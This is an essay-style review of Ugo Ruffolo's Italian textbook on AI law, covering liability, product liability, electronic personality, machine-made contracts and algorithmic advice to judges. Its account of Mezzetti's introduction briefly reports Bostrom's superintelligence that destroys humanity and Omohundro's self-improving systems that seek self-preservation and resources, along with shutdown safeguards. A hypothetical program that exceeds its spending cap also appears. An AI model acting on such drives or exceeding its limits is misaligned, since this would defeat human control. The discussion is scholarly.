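# Ugo Ruffolo's "XXVI lezioni di diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale" and the teaching of AI law in Italy

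## The book, its editor and its authors

*XXVI lezioni di diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Twenty-six lectures on the law of artificial intelligence") is an Italian law textbook edited by Ugo Ruffolo, a civil lawyer from the University of Bologna. Giappichelli, a Turin legal publisher, released it in 2021 in its series "Intelligenza artificiale e diritto". It has about 470 pages, 15 chapters and 26 numbered lectures. Twelve of the lectures contain two papers each, for a total of 38 papers by 33 people. Much of the book concerns self-learning AI, which is software whose behaviour comes from training data and may keep changing in use, so its maker cannot foresee every output.

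Giappichelli lets anyone read the detailed contents, the introduction and the first two pages of lecture I. For the rest, a reader needs the book or other papers by the same authors on the same subjects. The contents list every author's section headings, which make the topics clear, but many headings pose a question without giving the answer, as does the title of lecture XVI, "Machina delinquere potest?" (can a machine commit a crime?).

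### Ugo Ruffolo

Ruffolo was born in Soverato, Calabria, in 1942 and was nearly 80 when the book appeared. According to the CV on the University of Bologna's page *Ugo Ruffolo*, he began as an assistant at La Sapienza in Rome in 1970. He then held posts at the universities of Calabria and Perugia and, from 1986 to 1991, at LUISS in Rome. At Bologna he became full professor of civil law and of communication law. He also heads a law firm with offices in Bologna, Rome and Milan, has chaired or sat on the boards of large companies, and from 1996 edited a journal on liability, communication and business. He has stayed on at Bologna as an adjunct since leaving the full professorship, and the university was still announcing meetings of his AI and law seminar in October 2024.

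Before AI, Ruffolo worked on consumer law, advertising and the media. In the book's *Introduzione*, Luca Mezzetti calls him the founder of both consumer law and the law of advertising and communication in Italy, and credits him with a decisive part in founding AI law as well. Mezzetti is a colleague who was asked to introduce the book, so his praise may be generous. Bologna Business School's profile *Ugo Ruffolo* describes him more modestly as among the first in Italy to study how AI and law interact, especially in regulation and liability. He was certainly working on the subject before 2021, since he edited the volume *Intelligenza artificiale* (2020). At least 12 of the textbook's other contributors had already written for that volume, often on the same topics, so the textbook grew out of an existing group.

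### The law the lectures take for granted

Italy's Civil Code of 1942 contains the country's general rules of private law, which covers persons, property, contracts and harm between private parties. Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. In Italy it ordinarily depends on fault. Under article 2043 of the Code, anyone who wrongfully harms another person, intentionally or through carelessness, must pay compensation, and the victim has to prove the carelessness.

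Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault. Articles 2047 to 2054 set special rules, between fault-based and strict liability, for harm done by children, employees, animals, things in someone's keeping, collapsing buildings and vehicles. Article 2050 matters a great deal for this book. It makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity liable for the harm unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid it, which shifts the burden of proof from the victim to them.

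Italy's product liability rules come from a European directive of 1985. The victim must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the producer was careless. In lecture VIII, Andrea Amidei considers whether software counts as a product and what a "defect" is in a program that keeps learning.

All these rules were developed for people and the things they control. In *Presentazione del Volume La volontà macchinica*, Enrico Al Mureden (2024) writes that they rest on an unspoken assumption that every responsibility goes back to human action and intelligence, and he thinks lawyers should now ask whether the rules still fit. He also wrote a paper in Ruffolo's book on American law and automated vehicles.

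The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and its article 22 limits decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act, now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission only proposed it in April 2021, as the book was nearing print, and the proposal does not appear in any heading in the table of contents. The authors were teaching a subject with no general statute, and they built it from the Code, the GDPR and the rules of each sector.

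### The plan of the book

Lecture I consists of two papers by specialists from outside law. Maurizio Gabbrielli, a computer scientist, asks why AI is flourishing now when the basic principles of most of its techniques, including neural networks, are decades old. He traces the wish to mechanise reasoning back to Aristotle's syllogism and to the rotating paper discs that Ramon Llull used to combine concepts in the Middle Ages. Riccardo Rovatti, an electronic engineer, explains how algorithms learn, starting with games, and what that makes possible in legal work. Lecture II, by Luca Tomassini, is about AI in business and employment.

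Chapter III covers ethics. Paolo Moro examines whether a machine can be a subject with a will and responsibilities, and Monica Palmirani looks at how far anyone can explain an automated decision and at the weaknesses of article 22. Chapter IV combines human enhancement and electronic personality, which a foreign reader might expect to find apart. Three papers deal with human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities above their natural level, and Ruffolo and Amidei use the enhancement of soldiers as their test case. In lecture VI, Ruffolo turns to electronic personality, the proposed status of an AI system as a legal person able to hold duties or rights. Both topics concern the law of persons, since enhancement alters the human person and electronic personality would admit a new kind of person.

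Chapter V covers liability, with lectures on self-learning AI, product liability and autonomous vehicles. Chapter VI is devoted to contract. Chapter VII, on automated decisions, is the longest, at nearly 60 pages. It opens with predictive justice, the use of algorithms to forecast or propose the outcome of legal cases. Ruffolo compares the machine with an Advocate General, the officer of the EU's Court of Justice who proposes a solution that the judges may reject. Lagioia and Sartor (2021), in *Il sistema COMPAS*, examine a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and contrast several definitions of fairness. Separate lectures cover company directors and public offices that rely on algorithms.

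Chapter VIII covers criminal law, from predicting crime to punishing machines. The chapters after it are shorter and closer to business. They cover copyright and patents for what machines create, privacy (including a lecture by Amidei on data read from the brain), the data that factories produce, credit scoring by banks and insurers, and competition law, where the concern is that pricing programs may collude. Tax comes next to last, and the final lecture, on work, is only a few pages long.

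Ruffolo put the engineers first, presumably because a lawyer who does not know how a system learns cannot say who should have foreseen its mistakes. The book then covers persons, liability and contracts, which is roughly the order a civil lawyer would choose. Public law gets less space. Administrative decisions get one lecture of about a dozen pages, and no chapter deals with the state as regulator of AI. This is partly because there was little regulation to teach at the time, but a constitutional lawyer editing the same book that year would probably have started with a different subject.

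Ruffolo, the editor, wrote five papers alone and one with Amidei, which together fill roughly 90 pages, about a fifth of the book. These too are mostly on private law: four cover enhancement, electronic personality, liability for self-learning AI and autonomous vehicles, and the other two cover judicial decisions and crime. Amidei, who taught computing and law at Bologna on contract in 2021, has four papers, two of them with co-authors. Ruffolo, Amidei or both wrote or co-wrote nine of the 38 papers, and they wrote most of the liability chapter.

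### Who the authors are

Most of the authors are law professors. The University of Bologna's programme *Intelligenza Artificiale e Diritto* (2021), for the seminar Ruffolo ran that autumn, lists the posts of 20 of the 33. The largest group works in private and civil law and includes Ruffolo, Al Mureden, Massimo Franzoni, Dianora Poletti, Paola Manes and Giusella Finocchiaro, who also teaches internet law. Most other fields have one person each: Antonio D'Aloia for constitutional law, Pietro Manzini for EU law, Michele Caianiello for criminal procedure, Mariateresa Maggiolino for commercial law, Laura Ammannati for economic law and Moro for legal philosophy. Giovanni Sartor holds a chair in legal informatics, the study of computing in law. Lorenzo d'Avack, who wrote on enhancement, was president of Italy's National Bioethics Committee.

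Twelve of the 20 taught or had taught at Bologna. A Bologna programme will favour Bologna speakers, so the share in the whole book may be lower, but this is clearly a Bologna group with some outside contributors. Gabbrielli and Rovatti are the only computer scientist and engineer on the list, and their contributions end by page 40. After that, lawyers write nearly all the descriptions of how AI works.

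A few authors came from companies. Marilu Capparelli was Google's legal director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Alberto Vacchi was chairman and chief executive of IMA, a Bologna maker of packaging machines, and wrote two of the lectures. Lecture XXIII is about business practice in insurance and finance. People in these positions know things that professors learn late, such as what a supplier of connected machines writes into its contracts, or when in a loan application a human still looks at the file.

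Capparelli and Vacchi also have a stake in the answers. Capparelli's paper covers antitrust and copyright, and the European Commission had fined Google three times between 2017 and 2019 for abusing a dominant position. In lecture XXI, Vacchi discusses who holds the data that industrial machines generate and what the supplier may gain from processing them; IMA is such a supplier. None of this is evidence that either of them slanted an argument, but a student can reasonably want a second opinion in the same volume. The book offers one on antitrust, in lecture XXIV's academic papers by Maggiolino and Amidei and by Manzini, but none on copyright, since the companion to Capparelli's paper is about patents.

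The book is weakest on work. Vacchi, an employer, wrote the closing lecture on what AI does to jobs, and no paper is devoted to labour law. The gap was avoidable, since Ruffolo's 2020 volume included a long chapter on labour law by Sandro Mainardi.

### Mezzetti's introduction

Mezzetti, a professor of constitutional law at Bologna, wrote the 18-page introduction, which gives his own opinions rather than Ruffolo's. Ruffolo's lectures are largely about who is responsible for what a machine does, while Mezzetti starts from the question of whether machines will surpass human intelligence and become independent of it.

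Mezzetti sets out three meanings of "singularity", the supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at every mental task would design still better machines, and would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge compared the moment to the surface of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly and ends with human and machine intelligence merged. Mezzetti gives Kurzweil by far the most space and finds his scenarios less fantastic than they sound, given what technology has already done against disease and poverty.

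He contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's catalogue of existential risks, which runs from sudden extinction to the slow loss of everything humans value, and with Bostrom's later picture of a superintelligence that destroys humanity as an obstacle to its goals or as a side effect of pursuing them. In a long footnote, he reports the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that any self-improving system would develop drives for efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. On this view, such a system would do whatever its goals required unless it had very careful instructions. Mezzetti adds that it is hard to find strategies that would reliably produce what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "friendly" AI.

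Mezzetti then turns to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. He separates the question of which values designers build in from the question of how much control people keep once the system is running. The only legislative text he discusses is the Commission's draft regulation, which was then on its way to the European Parliament and the Council. He reads it as requiring algorithms to learn from data that reflect European values such as dignity, liberty and the rule of law.

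Mezzetti's long, mixed list of safeguards includes systems whose workings people can interpret, new professions (trainers who correct algorithms, "translators" who find the cause of an error, and inspectors), systems that monitor and repair themselves, ethics committees, independent authorities and public debate. One proposal would let a person, a committee or another AI that cannot improve itself shut down a self-improving AI. Mezzetti takes much of the list from James Barrat's popular book *Our Final Invention*, and does not rank the items or say which of them the law could impose. That omission matters in a law textbook because a duty to keep a shutdown mechanism is a very different kind of rule from a call for public debate.

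Mezzetti is more interesting on where the values should come from. The introduction opens by pairing the moon landing with Auschwitz, and he asks the reader to remember both when deciding what to load into machines. He says society's values need cleaning before anyone copies them, and he wants informed people to do it. Science is not democratic, he writes, and he has no patience with debate led by influencers and their followers. His remedy is mass scientific education, repeated throughout life. This is hard to reconcile with his wish for shared values, because until the education has worked, a fairly small group would be choosing on everyone's behalf. Mezzetti himself warns against an oligarchy that controls the algorithms and the databases.

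Mezzetti gives less thought to the technical side. He holds that ethical codes, together with databases of millions of situations, images and cases, meet the need to load values into machines, yet only a few pages earlier he calls the ethical tuning of AI the thorniest problem of all. Near the end he borrows the scientist James Lovelock's hope that hyperintelligent machines would protect organic life because they too depend on a habitable planet. Omohundro's resource-hungry system counts against this hope, but Mezzetti does not return to it. He closes by setting aside "hysteria and catastrophism" and asking that science serve both liberty and equality.

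## Liability for harm and legal personality for machines

In lectures VII and IX, Ruffolo claims that existing civil liability rules, suitably reinterpreted, can deal with most of the harm that self-learning AI causes. His slogan, "no need to reinvent the wheel", comes from a 2016 American article by J. Levy on driverless cars. Ruffolo makes the same case at length in *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità. «Persona elettronica» e teoria dell'illecito* (2022), whose headings closely follow those of lecture VII. The paper also covers electronic personality and machine crime, the subjects of lectures VI and XVI.

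Continental lawyers treat a civil code as complete. A judge who finds no rule on a point can extend an existing one, reason by analogy or apply general principles, so careful reading shows that the code already covers many supposed gaps. New statutes can disrupt parts of the system that their drafters didn't consider. Ruffolo would therefore keep legislation mainly for the technical rules of each sector, though he accepts that product liability law may need some changes. He also notes that autonomous and ordinary cars will share the roads for a long time, and that the old rules will govern both in the meantime.

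Ruffolo's evidence is historical. The Napoleonic Code had a full article on harm done by animals but only a passing phrase on harm done by things. French judges later built that phrase into a general liability that covered machines and cars. Italian history supports his argument less well. Italian lawyers were slower to read their old code this way, and in 1942 the legislature wrote new articles on dangerous activities and vehicles. So the two rules he relies on most, article 2050 and product liability, both began as new legislation for earlier dangers.

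### The Civil Code, article by article

| Article | Who pays | Defence | Ruffolo's view for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2047 | Whoever supervises a person incapable of understanding or intention | They could not have prevented the act | Does not apply |
| 2048 | Parents, guardians and teachers, for minors, pupils and apprentices | They could not have prevented the act | Does not apply |
| 2049 | Employers, for their employees' unlawful acts at work | None of their own, once the victim proves the employee's wrong | Does not apply |
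| 2050 | Whoever carries on a dangerous activity | They took all suitable measures to avoid the harm | Applies where AI makes the activity dangerous |
| 2051 | Whoever has a thing in their keeping | A chance event outside their control | Applies to keepers, and to trainers who have the system in their keeping |
| 2052 | The owner or user of an animal, even one that has escaped | A chance event outside their control | Does not apply |
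| 2054 | The driver and, jointly, the owner of a vehicle | The driver did everything possible, or the vehicle was moving against the owner's will; neither defence covers construction or maintenance faults | Applies |

Ruffolo quickly rejects articles 2047 and 2048 because both concern human minds that are immature or impaired. Article 2049, which makes employers liable for their employees' unlawful acts, is harder to reject, since a firm that replaces a clerk with a program might well be equally liable for the program's mistakes. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner takes that view and treats software agents as digital assistants for whose acts the principal is liable. Ruffolo replies that the article requires an unlawful act by the employee, which presupposes human awareness and will. This reply is rather formal, and unless another rule covered the program, it would let the firm reduce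 its liability by replacing the clerk.

A group of experts advising Italy's Ministry of Economic Development wrote in 2019 that the analogy between AI and animals was "not without charm". Ruffolo disagrees. He argues that an animal's intelligence is limited but general, whereas AI is narrow. An animal learns that fire burns and that heavy things fall, and it reacts sensibly to surprises. This contrast was more convincing in 2021 than it is now. His other argument has held up better. The Code has separate rules for living creatures and for things, and AI is a thing, however intelligent it is. The choice makes little financial difference, because articles 2051 and 2052 allow the same defence.

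He also compares AI with the slaves of ancient Rome. Roman lawyers argued for centuries about who should pay for a slave's wrongs, what a buyer could claim for hidden faults of character, and whether a slave could run a business with a separate fund, the *peculium*. Ruffolo concludes that European private law has long dealt with property that learns and acts by itself. The comparison is good evidence that the law is not wholly unprepared for AI, but it is little help in choosing a rule. The closest modern equivalent of the master's liability is article 2049, which he rejects.

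Ruffolo thinks that whoever trains a self-learning system should be liable alongside the manufacturer, because the system's behaviour depends partly on its training. By trainer he means anyone who teaches the system or exposes it to experiences that shape its behaviour. Article 2050 covers trainers whose activity is dangerous, article 2051 covers those who have custody of the system, and ordinary fault under article 2043 covers the rest. A contractor who trains a model that looks harmless and then hands it over would probably be liable only under article 2043, and the victim would have to prove carelessness.

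### Product liability and dangerous activities

Amidei's lecture VIII covers what counts as a product and as a defect, how product and service merge in connected devices, and how opacity affects the burden of proof. Under the 1985 directive, a product was a movable thing or electricity, and the definition did not mention software. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect, a test that is hard to apply to a program that has changed since its sale. The victim's burden of proof stayed the same even when nobody could see how the program had reached its output.

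Ruffolo accepts the view that software resembles electricity and counts as a component of the device that contains it. He also treats the author of the learning algorithm as the producer of a component, directly liable to victims. The algorithm would be defective if it lacked built-in blocks against harmful or unlawful behaviour. He compares these blocks to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but limits them to obeying the law and excludes moral choices. He wants them to prevent every development leading to harm. This standard is very demanding, because a court that took it literally would treat any harmful output as proof of a defect.

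He also wants victims to be able to use article 2050 in addition to product liability. Italian courts have already allowed this when the danger of making a product carries over into the product itself, as with gas cylinders, fireworks, medicines and blood products. Article 2050 requires no defect, and it covers business property, which product liability excludes. If consumers were limited to product liability, Ruffolo points out, they could have less protection than companies. If the same accident damaged a private bicycle and a firm's machine, only the firm could rely on article 2050.

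The main advantage concerns development risk, the risk of a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time. A producer who proves such a defect escapes product liability. Ruffolo argues that a high development risk is itself a reason to call production dangerous where technology moves so fast that older models stay in use after they have become unsafe by newer standards. Article 2050 then applies, but a producer is not liable if it took all the suitable safety measures, which a court judges by what people knew at the time. Omitting one makes the producer liable even for harm that the measure would not have prevented.

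It is less clear whether EU law permits this. The EU's Court of Justice has stopped member states from keeping product liability rules more generous than the directive, but has allowed other regimes that rest on different grounds, such as hidden defects or fault. Ruffolo treats these two grounds as examples, not a complete list, and adds article 2050 to them. His argument works well for products that are dangerous without being defective, but less well for development risk, where the danger consists of possible defects and a court could fairly say that the victim is really bringing a product liability claim.

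Other Italian scholars reject or doubt the article 2050 reading. Ruffolo cites Procida Mirabelli di Lauro, who finds the article's text "rather disappointing", and lists Salanitro and Lepore as opponents. He expected the AI Act to strengthen his case, since classing a system as high-risk in effect declares it dangerous. But the Act's high-risk list includes programs that sort job applications or score borrowers. These can treat people very unfairly without being dangerous in the sense of article 2050, so the classification supports his reading less than he expected.

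### A self-driving car injures a pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving itself at dusk while the person at the wheel is meant to watch the road. A woman crosses outside the pedestrian crossing, the software fails to recognise her, and the car hits her and breaks her leg.

The pedestrian's easiest claim is under article 2054. The driver must show that they did everything possible to avoid the accident, which is difficult for someone who had stopped watching, and Ruffolo suspects that supervising a car takes more concentration than driving one. The owner is jointly liable. Under the same article, both are liable for construction defects, including faulty software, even if they did nothing wrong, whereas the manufacturer can plead development risk. In practice, the compulsory motor insurer pays her and may then pursue the manufacturer. Her compensation may be reduced if she was careless in crossing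 where she did.

Article 2051 also makes the owner liable, as keeper of the car. It is unclear whether harmful behaviour the car has learned by itself counts as a chance event. If it did, the keeper would escape liability in exactly the cases where self-learning matters. Article 2052 would apply if a horse were pulling the vehicle, a comparison Ruffolo likes. The carter held the reins loosely while the horse kept to the road, and was liable for the horse's misbehaviour as well as for reckless driving. Articles 2047 and 2048 do not apply here. Article 2049 applies only if the driver was at work, in which case the employer is liable for the driver's inattention.

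Someone injured by a self-driving car can use product liability against the manufacturer if she can prove a defect. To use article 2050, she must persuade the court that making self-driving cars is a dangerous activity. Italian courts have traditionally held that making cars is not one. Self-driving cars may be up to 90% safer overall, on the figure Ruffolo gives, yet create new dangers for particular people, such as pedestrians who cross in the wrong place. He calls this an apparent paradox and thinks the uneven danger may be enough for article 2050 to apply.

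The argument would, awkwardly, hold makers of the safer car to a stricter rule than makers of the ordinary car it replaces. Almost any safety device also shifts some risk from one group to another. Ruffolo himself writes that economic analysis favours leaving the manufacturer's strict liability as it is. He suggests compulsory insurance, or a fund that manufacturers contribute to, to pay victims when nobody is liable. Either would probably help the pedestrian more than an argument about article 2050.

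He also expects even a fully driverless car to have a human "in command", because the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, however, an amendment has let an approved automated driving system satisfy this requirement where national law permits it.

Ruffolo would not let programmers make a self-driving car drive off a cliff, even if that were the only way to save a pedestrian. The defence of necessity may cover a human driver in that position whichever choice they make, and no one is obliged to be a hero. A car programmed to sacrifice its passengers might even be defective, since a murderer could kill them by stepping in front of it on a clifftop bend. Giuseppe Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor have proposed an "ethical knob" that would let users set the car's priorities in advance. Ruffolo doubts that the defence of necessity covers a choice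 made in advance, and asks what happens to a driver who borrows the car without knowing how the owner set the knob.

Al Mureden's paper in lecture IX discusses the United States, where pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, can limit a manufacturer's liability. Most accident claims there arise under state law. If the manufacturer complied with a federal safety standard, a court can sometimes dismiss such a claim because it would interfere with a choice the federal regulator made. Compliance protects an Italian manufacturer much less. It avoids liability only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so passing every test does not protect it from an injured pedestrian's claim.

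### How the law has changed since 2021

The EU has replaced the 1985 rules with *Direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2024). Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Italy's government sent its draft decree to Parliament on 7 August 2026 (Camera dei Deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853*, 2026). The draft still needed opinions from parliamentary committees and a final vote by the Council of Ministers.

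The draft decree settles much of what Amidei treated as uncertain. Under the draft, software is a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is due to software or a missing safety update while the manufacturer still controls the product.

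The draft makes the pedestrian's case much easier to prove. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to produce relevant evidence, such as driving logs or test records. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the software is so complex that proving her case is excessively difficult even after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer may rebut each of these presumptions.

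The draft treats Ruffolo's algorithm author and trainer differently. It makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and a component can be intangible, so a company that supplies a car's learning software is covered. However, a recital of the directive excludes mere source code, so someone who only devised the method is probably not liable as a manufacturer. Trainers have no category of their own. A trainer counts as a system's manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it on the market or into service. Other trainers are covered by the Civil Code instead.

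Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, finds that the new directive is largely based on the old regime and that its main changes concern digital products and easier proof. This supports Ruffolo's position fairly well, since he had always allowed for some repair of product liability. But the changes in proof matter most to people harmed by opaque software, and it is hard to see how judges could have made those changes through interpretation alone, without a detailed statute.

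The draft also leaves the article 2050 debate unresolved. It keeps the development-risk defence, so victims still have a reason to claim on another basis, and it expressly preserves their right to claim under other liability regimes. It does not specify whether article 2050 is such a regime when the danger comes from a defect.

The EU has done less for claims based on fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A pedestrian who sues the careless trainer of an AI system under article 2043 therefore depends on national rules of proof.

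Italy's national AI law, Law 132/2025, gave the government twelve months from October 2025 to legislate on this point, among others. The mandate calls for protection of injured people, including special rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk classes. The product liability draft does not carry out this mandate. It is based on a separate law of March 2026 and does not cite Law 132/2025. The mandate is evidence against Ruffolo's broader claim, since Parliament evidently thought the Code's general rules of proof might be inadequate for AI.

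### Electronic personality and machine crime

A more radical way to compensate victims would be to make the machine itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become electronic persons, responsible for the damage they cause. Ruffolo calls this simplistic. A machine has only the assets that someone gives it. If it alone were liable, victims could recover no more than those assets, while its manufacturer, owner and trainer, who usually have more money, would owe nothing.

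He adds that article 2043 requires fault, which is difficult to apply to machines. If courts dropped that requirement for machines, a person knocked over by a robot would recover damages, while a person knocked over by a careful jogger would not. If courts kept it, they would have to invent a concept of a robot's state of mind.

The objection about money holds only if the machine's liability replaces everyone else's. Ruffolo notes that the manufacturer, keeper and trainer could remain liable alongside it. In that case victims would lose nothing, though they would also gain little from electronic personality. The European Parliament took a similar view in October 2020, declaring that AI systems did not need legal personality and that liability regimes that worked needed only specific adjustments.

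Ruffolo takes legal personality more seriously as a way to protect the machine. Roman law gradually came to protect slaves from their masters' worst cruelty while still treating them as property, and modern law protects animals as sentient beings even though people own them. He thinks there would be an ethical duty to grant at least partial personality to a machine with general intelligence. He finds promise in Teubner's idea that the capacity to decide and communicate is what matters, and does not want to make human-like self-awareness the test. In Lecture VI he also considers the machine as its owner's agent in contracts.

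These precedents only partly support him. The law protects animals because they can suffer, and Ruffolo expects thinking machines to be easier to build than feeling ones. If a machine feels nothing, it is unclear what its rights would protect. He asks how intelligent an entity must be to deserve rights and leaves the question open.

Other authors in the book raise the same questions. Massimo Franzoni ends his paper on privacy with a section on whether AI has rights, and Vittorio Manes ends his on criminal justice with one on whether a machine can commit a crime. Ruffolo also quotes an earlier paper by Paolo Moro, who closed it by asking whether a new generation of rights and duties was beginning for humans and artificial subjects.

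Ruffolo takes a firmer position on crime, arguing that a machine with legal personality could commit an offence, as a company can. Lawyers long held that companies could not, because they have no minds of their own. Italy abandoned that position in practice with Legislative Decree 231/2001, under which companies face fines, confiscation and bans for crimes that people commit in their interest. Some English-language authors distinguish self-consciousness from awareness of what one is doing, and argue that a program that pursues a goal has enough of that awareness to count as acting deliberately.

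He would keep the rule that there is no crime without a law, but he thinks the rule that there is no crime without fault could weaken or disappear for machines, because it exists to protect humans. A court could respond to the danger itself by restraining, correcting or deleting the machine.

The comparison with companies is weakest on deterrence. A fine on a company costs its shareholders money, and its managers have reason to prevent the next one. Deleting a program deters nobody unless its owner feels the loss. Otherwise, deletion is only a safety order, and Ruffolo accepts that such orders would already be useful today against the machine as property, with its owner as the defendant.

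## Contracts, automated decisions and data

The Italian Civil Code defines a contract as an agreement, and lawyers usually look for that agreement in what two people intended. When a program picks the supplier, quantity and price, it is hard to say who intended what. Lecture X deals with this problem in two papers, by Dianora Poletti and Francesco Di Giovanni.

### Contracts made by machines

Poletti sorts contracts by whether they are "behind" AI, "surrounded" by it or "inside" it. A contract behind AI is most naturally read as one through which a firm buys or licenses a system. People still make the contracts surrounded by AI, but programs may help them find a partner, draft the terms or monitor performance. For a contract inside AI, the program determines whether to contract and on what terms. Poletti gives a separate section to "black box" contracts, in which nobody can reconstruct how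 the program arrived at the terms.

Contracts for AI have become a large part of commercial practice. Ferrari's *Contrattualizzare AI in banca e assicurazione* (2026) lists fraud checks, complaints, insurance claims, credit scoring and cybersecurity among the tasks that banks and insurers now give to AI. Ferrari thinks an ordinary software contract with a few extra clauses on privacy and security is no longer enough, because the contract has become one of the main ways a bank governs the system. Fedi (2025) adds that the AI Act applies alongside contract law, and expects companies to negotiate clauses that supplement the Act and sometimes supersede it. However, while a clause can decide which company bears the cost of a breach, it cannot release either company from a duty that the Act imposes.

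Di Giovanni discusses control and foreseeability. A person who uses a self-learning program to make contracts may not know what it will agree to. His paper moves from rules on the contract to rules on how people use the machines. This seems the right direction, because a spending cap or a human check on large orders prevents more trouble than a doctrine a court applies afterwards.

In lecture VI, Ruffolo asks whether a machine that makes contracts is its owner's agent, a messenger or merely a "knowing slave". The answer matters in a hypothetical case where a restaurant owner uses a program to buy supplies and tells it to spend no more than €5,000 on any order. The program predicts a shortage and orders €9,000 of olive oil from a seller who doesn't know about the limit.

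If the program is an agent, it has exceeded its authority. The contract does not bind the owner unless the owner later approves it or carelessly led the seller to believe that the program had authority. The seller would normally claim damages from the agent, but a program has no money. The Code also requires an agent to be capable of understanding and intention, so a program fits the rules on agency badly.

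A messenger only carries someone else's decision. If the messenger garbles it, the Code treats the error as the sender's own mistake, and the owner can escape the contract only if the mistake is essential and the seller could have recognised it. A seller might recognise the mistake in an order nine times the usual size. The rule is hard to apply here because the owner never decided to buy this oil, so there is no original message to compare with the order.

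Roman law let a master acquire what a slave bought. The seller could sue the master for the full price if the master had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of a business. Otherwise, the seller could usually recover only up to the value of the slave's separate fund. A modern version could limit the restaurant owner's debt to the program's budget. But under article 2740 of the Code, debtors answer for their debts with everything they own unless a statute provides otherwise. A separate fund for software would therefore need legislation, which fits poorly with the author's view that few new rules are needed.

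The owner should probably pay. The owner chose the program and could have built the cap into it, whereas the seller could not see the cap. Some Italian lawyers reach a similar result by comparing the program to a blank sheet that its user has signed in advance. Neither the AI Act nor Law 132/2025 has a rule on whom such a contract binds.

### An adviser for the judge

Ruffolo, in *Giustizia predittiva e machina sapiens quale “ausiliario” del giudice umano*, an advance text of lecture XI, proposes giving judges a machine adviser, at least in civil and administrative cases. The adviser would be a self-learning system, and the proposal works as follows:

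1. A public body examines the system before any court uses it. This could be a ministry, a new authority or an office under the High Council of the Judiciary, which governs Italian judges. The supplier shows it the code and the training history in confidence.
2. In each case, the machine reads the whole file, the legislation and the earlier judgments. It drafts a judgment that answers every claim and every defence.
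3. The judge must consider the draft.
4. The judge is free to reject it but must explain why. The machine may have made a mistake, or the law may need a new interpretation because society has changed.

Ruffolo (2021), in *Machina iuris-dicere potest?*, calls the machine's opinion "mandatory but not binding" and compares it to that of an Advocate General. The comparison understates his proposal. The EU's Court of Justice can depart from its Advocate General's opinion without giving reasons, so Ruffolo's machine would constrain the judge more than an Advocate General constrains the Court.

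In *Giustizia predittiva, decisione algoritmica e ruolo ancillare della machina*, Ruffolo (2022) insists that a human must decide. He bases this on the dignity of the person on trial, and expressly not on doubt about what machines can do.

His main argument for the adviser is legal certainty, meaning that people should be able to predict how a court will judge their conduct. A statute normally applies only to the future, but a judgment that changes the law applies the change to events from years before, and the losing party in that first case could not have seen it coming. Ruffolo accepts that judges must adapt old rules, but objects to those who use the text as a pretext for imposing their own values. He thinks the difference between adapting rules and inventing them would be easier to see if judges had to answer a draft based on existing law.

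He also thinks lawyers compare a poor machine with an ideal judge. Real Italian judges are career officials who enter through a competitive examination in law, and nobody tests their empathy or balance. They have heavy caseloads, and a judge who supervised prisoners last month may have to decide a difficult company case today. Ruffolo reports that people asked who should try them mostly answer "the machine, if I'm innocent; the human judge, if I'm guilty", though he cites no survey. He adds that judges work without qualified assistants, which has been less true since Italy began hiring thousands of temporary court staff in 2022.

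Ruffolo cites experiments in which programs predicted the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights or the US Supreme Court better than lawyers did. These experiments support the claim that judgments are predictable, but they are weaker evidence that a program would give good advice, because it could predict well by learning the judges' bad habits.

Opacity is a more serious problem. Ruffolo concedes that a machine can write impeccable reasons that merely imitate human reasoning and do not explain how it reached its result. Judges would then have to rebut arguments that had not produced the conclusion. His answer is the official examination in step 1, since analysing the program in every trial would be unrealistic. The examination could show that the system is reliable in general, but a litigant wants to know what went wrong in their own case. Ruffolo would send such complaints to the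 same body that approved the system, without a full adversarial hearing, arguing that the judge makes the decision anyway.

Whoever controls that body would also have influence over every court. The first candidate on Ruffolo's list is a ministry, although he worries a good deal about judges taking over the legislature's work.

Another risk is that judges will defer to the draft. Ruffolo replies to the complaint that lazy judges would simply copy it by saying that such judges already neglect the file, and that having to deal with a complete draft would make them more careful. His reply does not address conscientious judges who have too much to do. Under his scheme, judges must explain why they disagree with the draft but not why they agree, so agreeing takes less work on a busy day. Luca Enriques, who wrote lecture XII on company directors, had raised the same worry about boards in an earlier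 essay, where he asked whether directors have a duty to consult algorithms and whether they may end up subservient to them.

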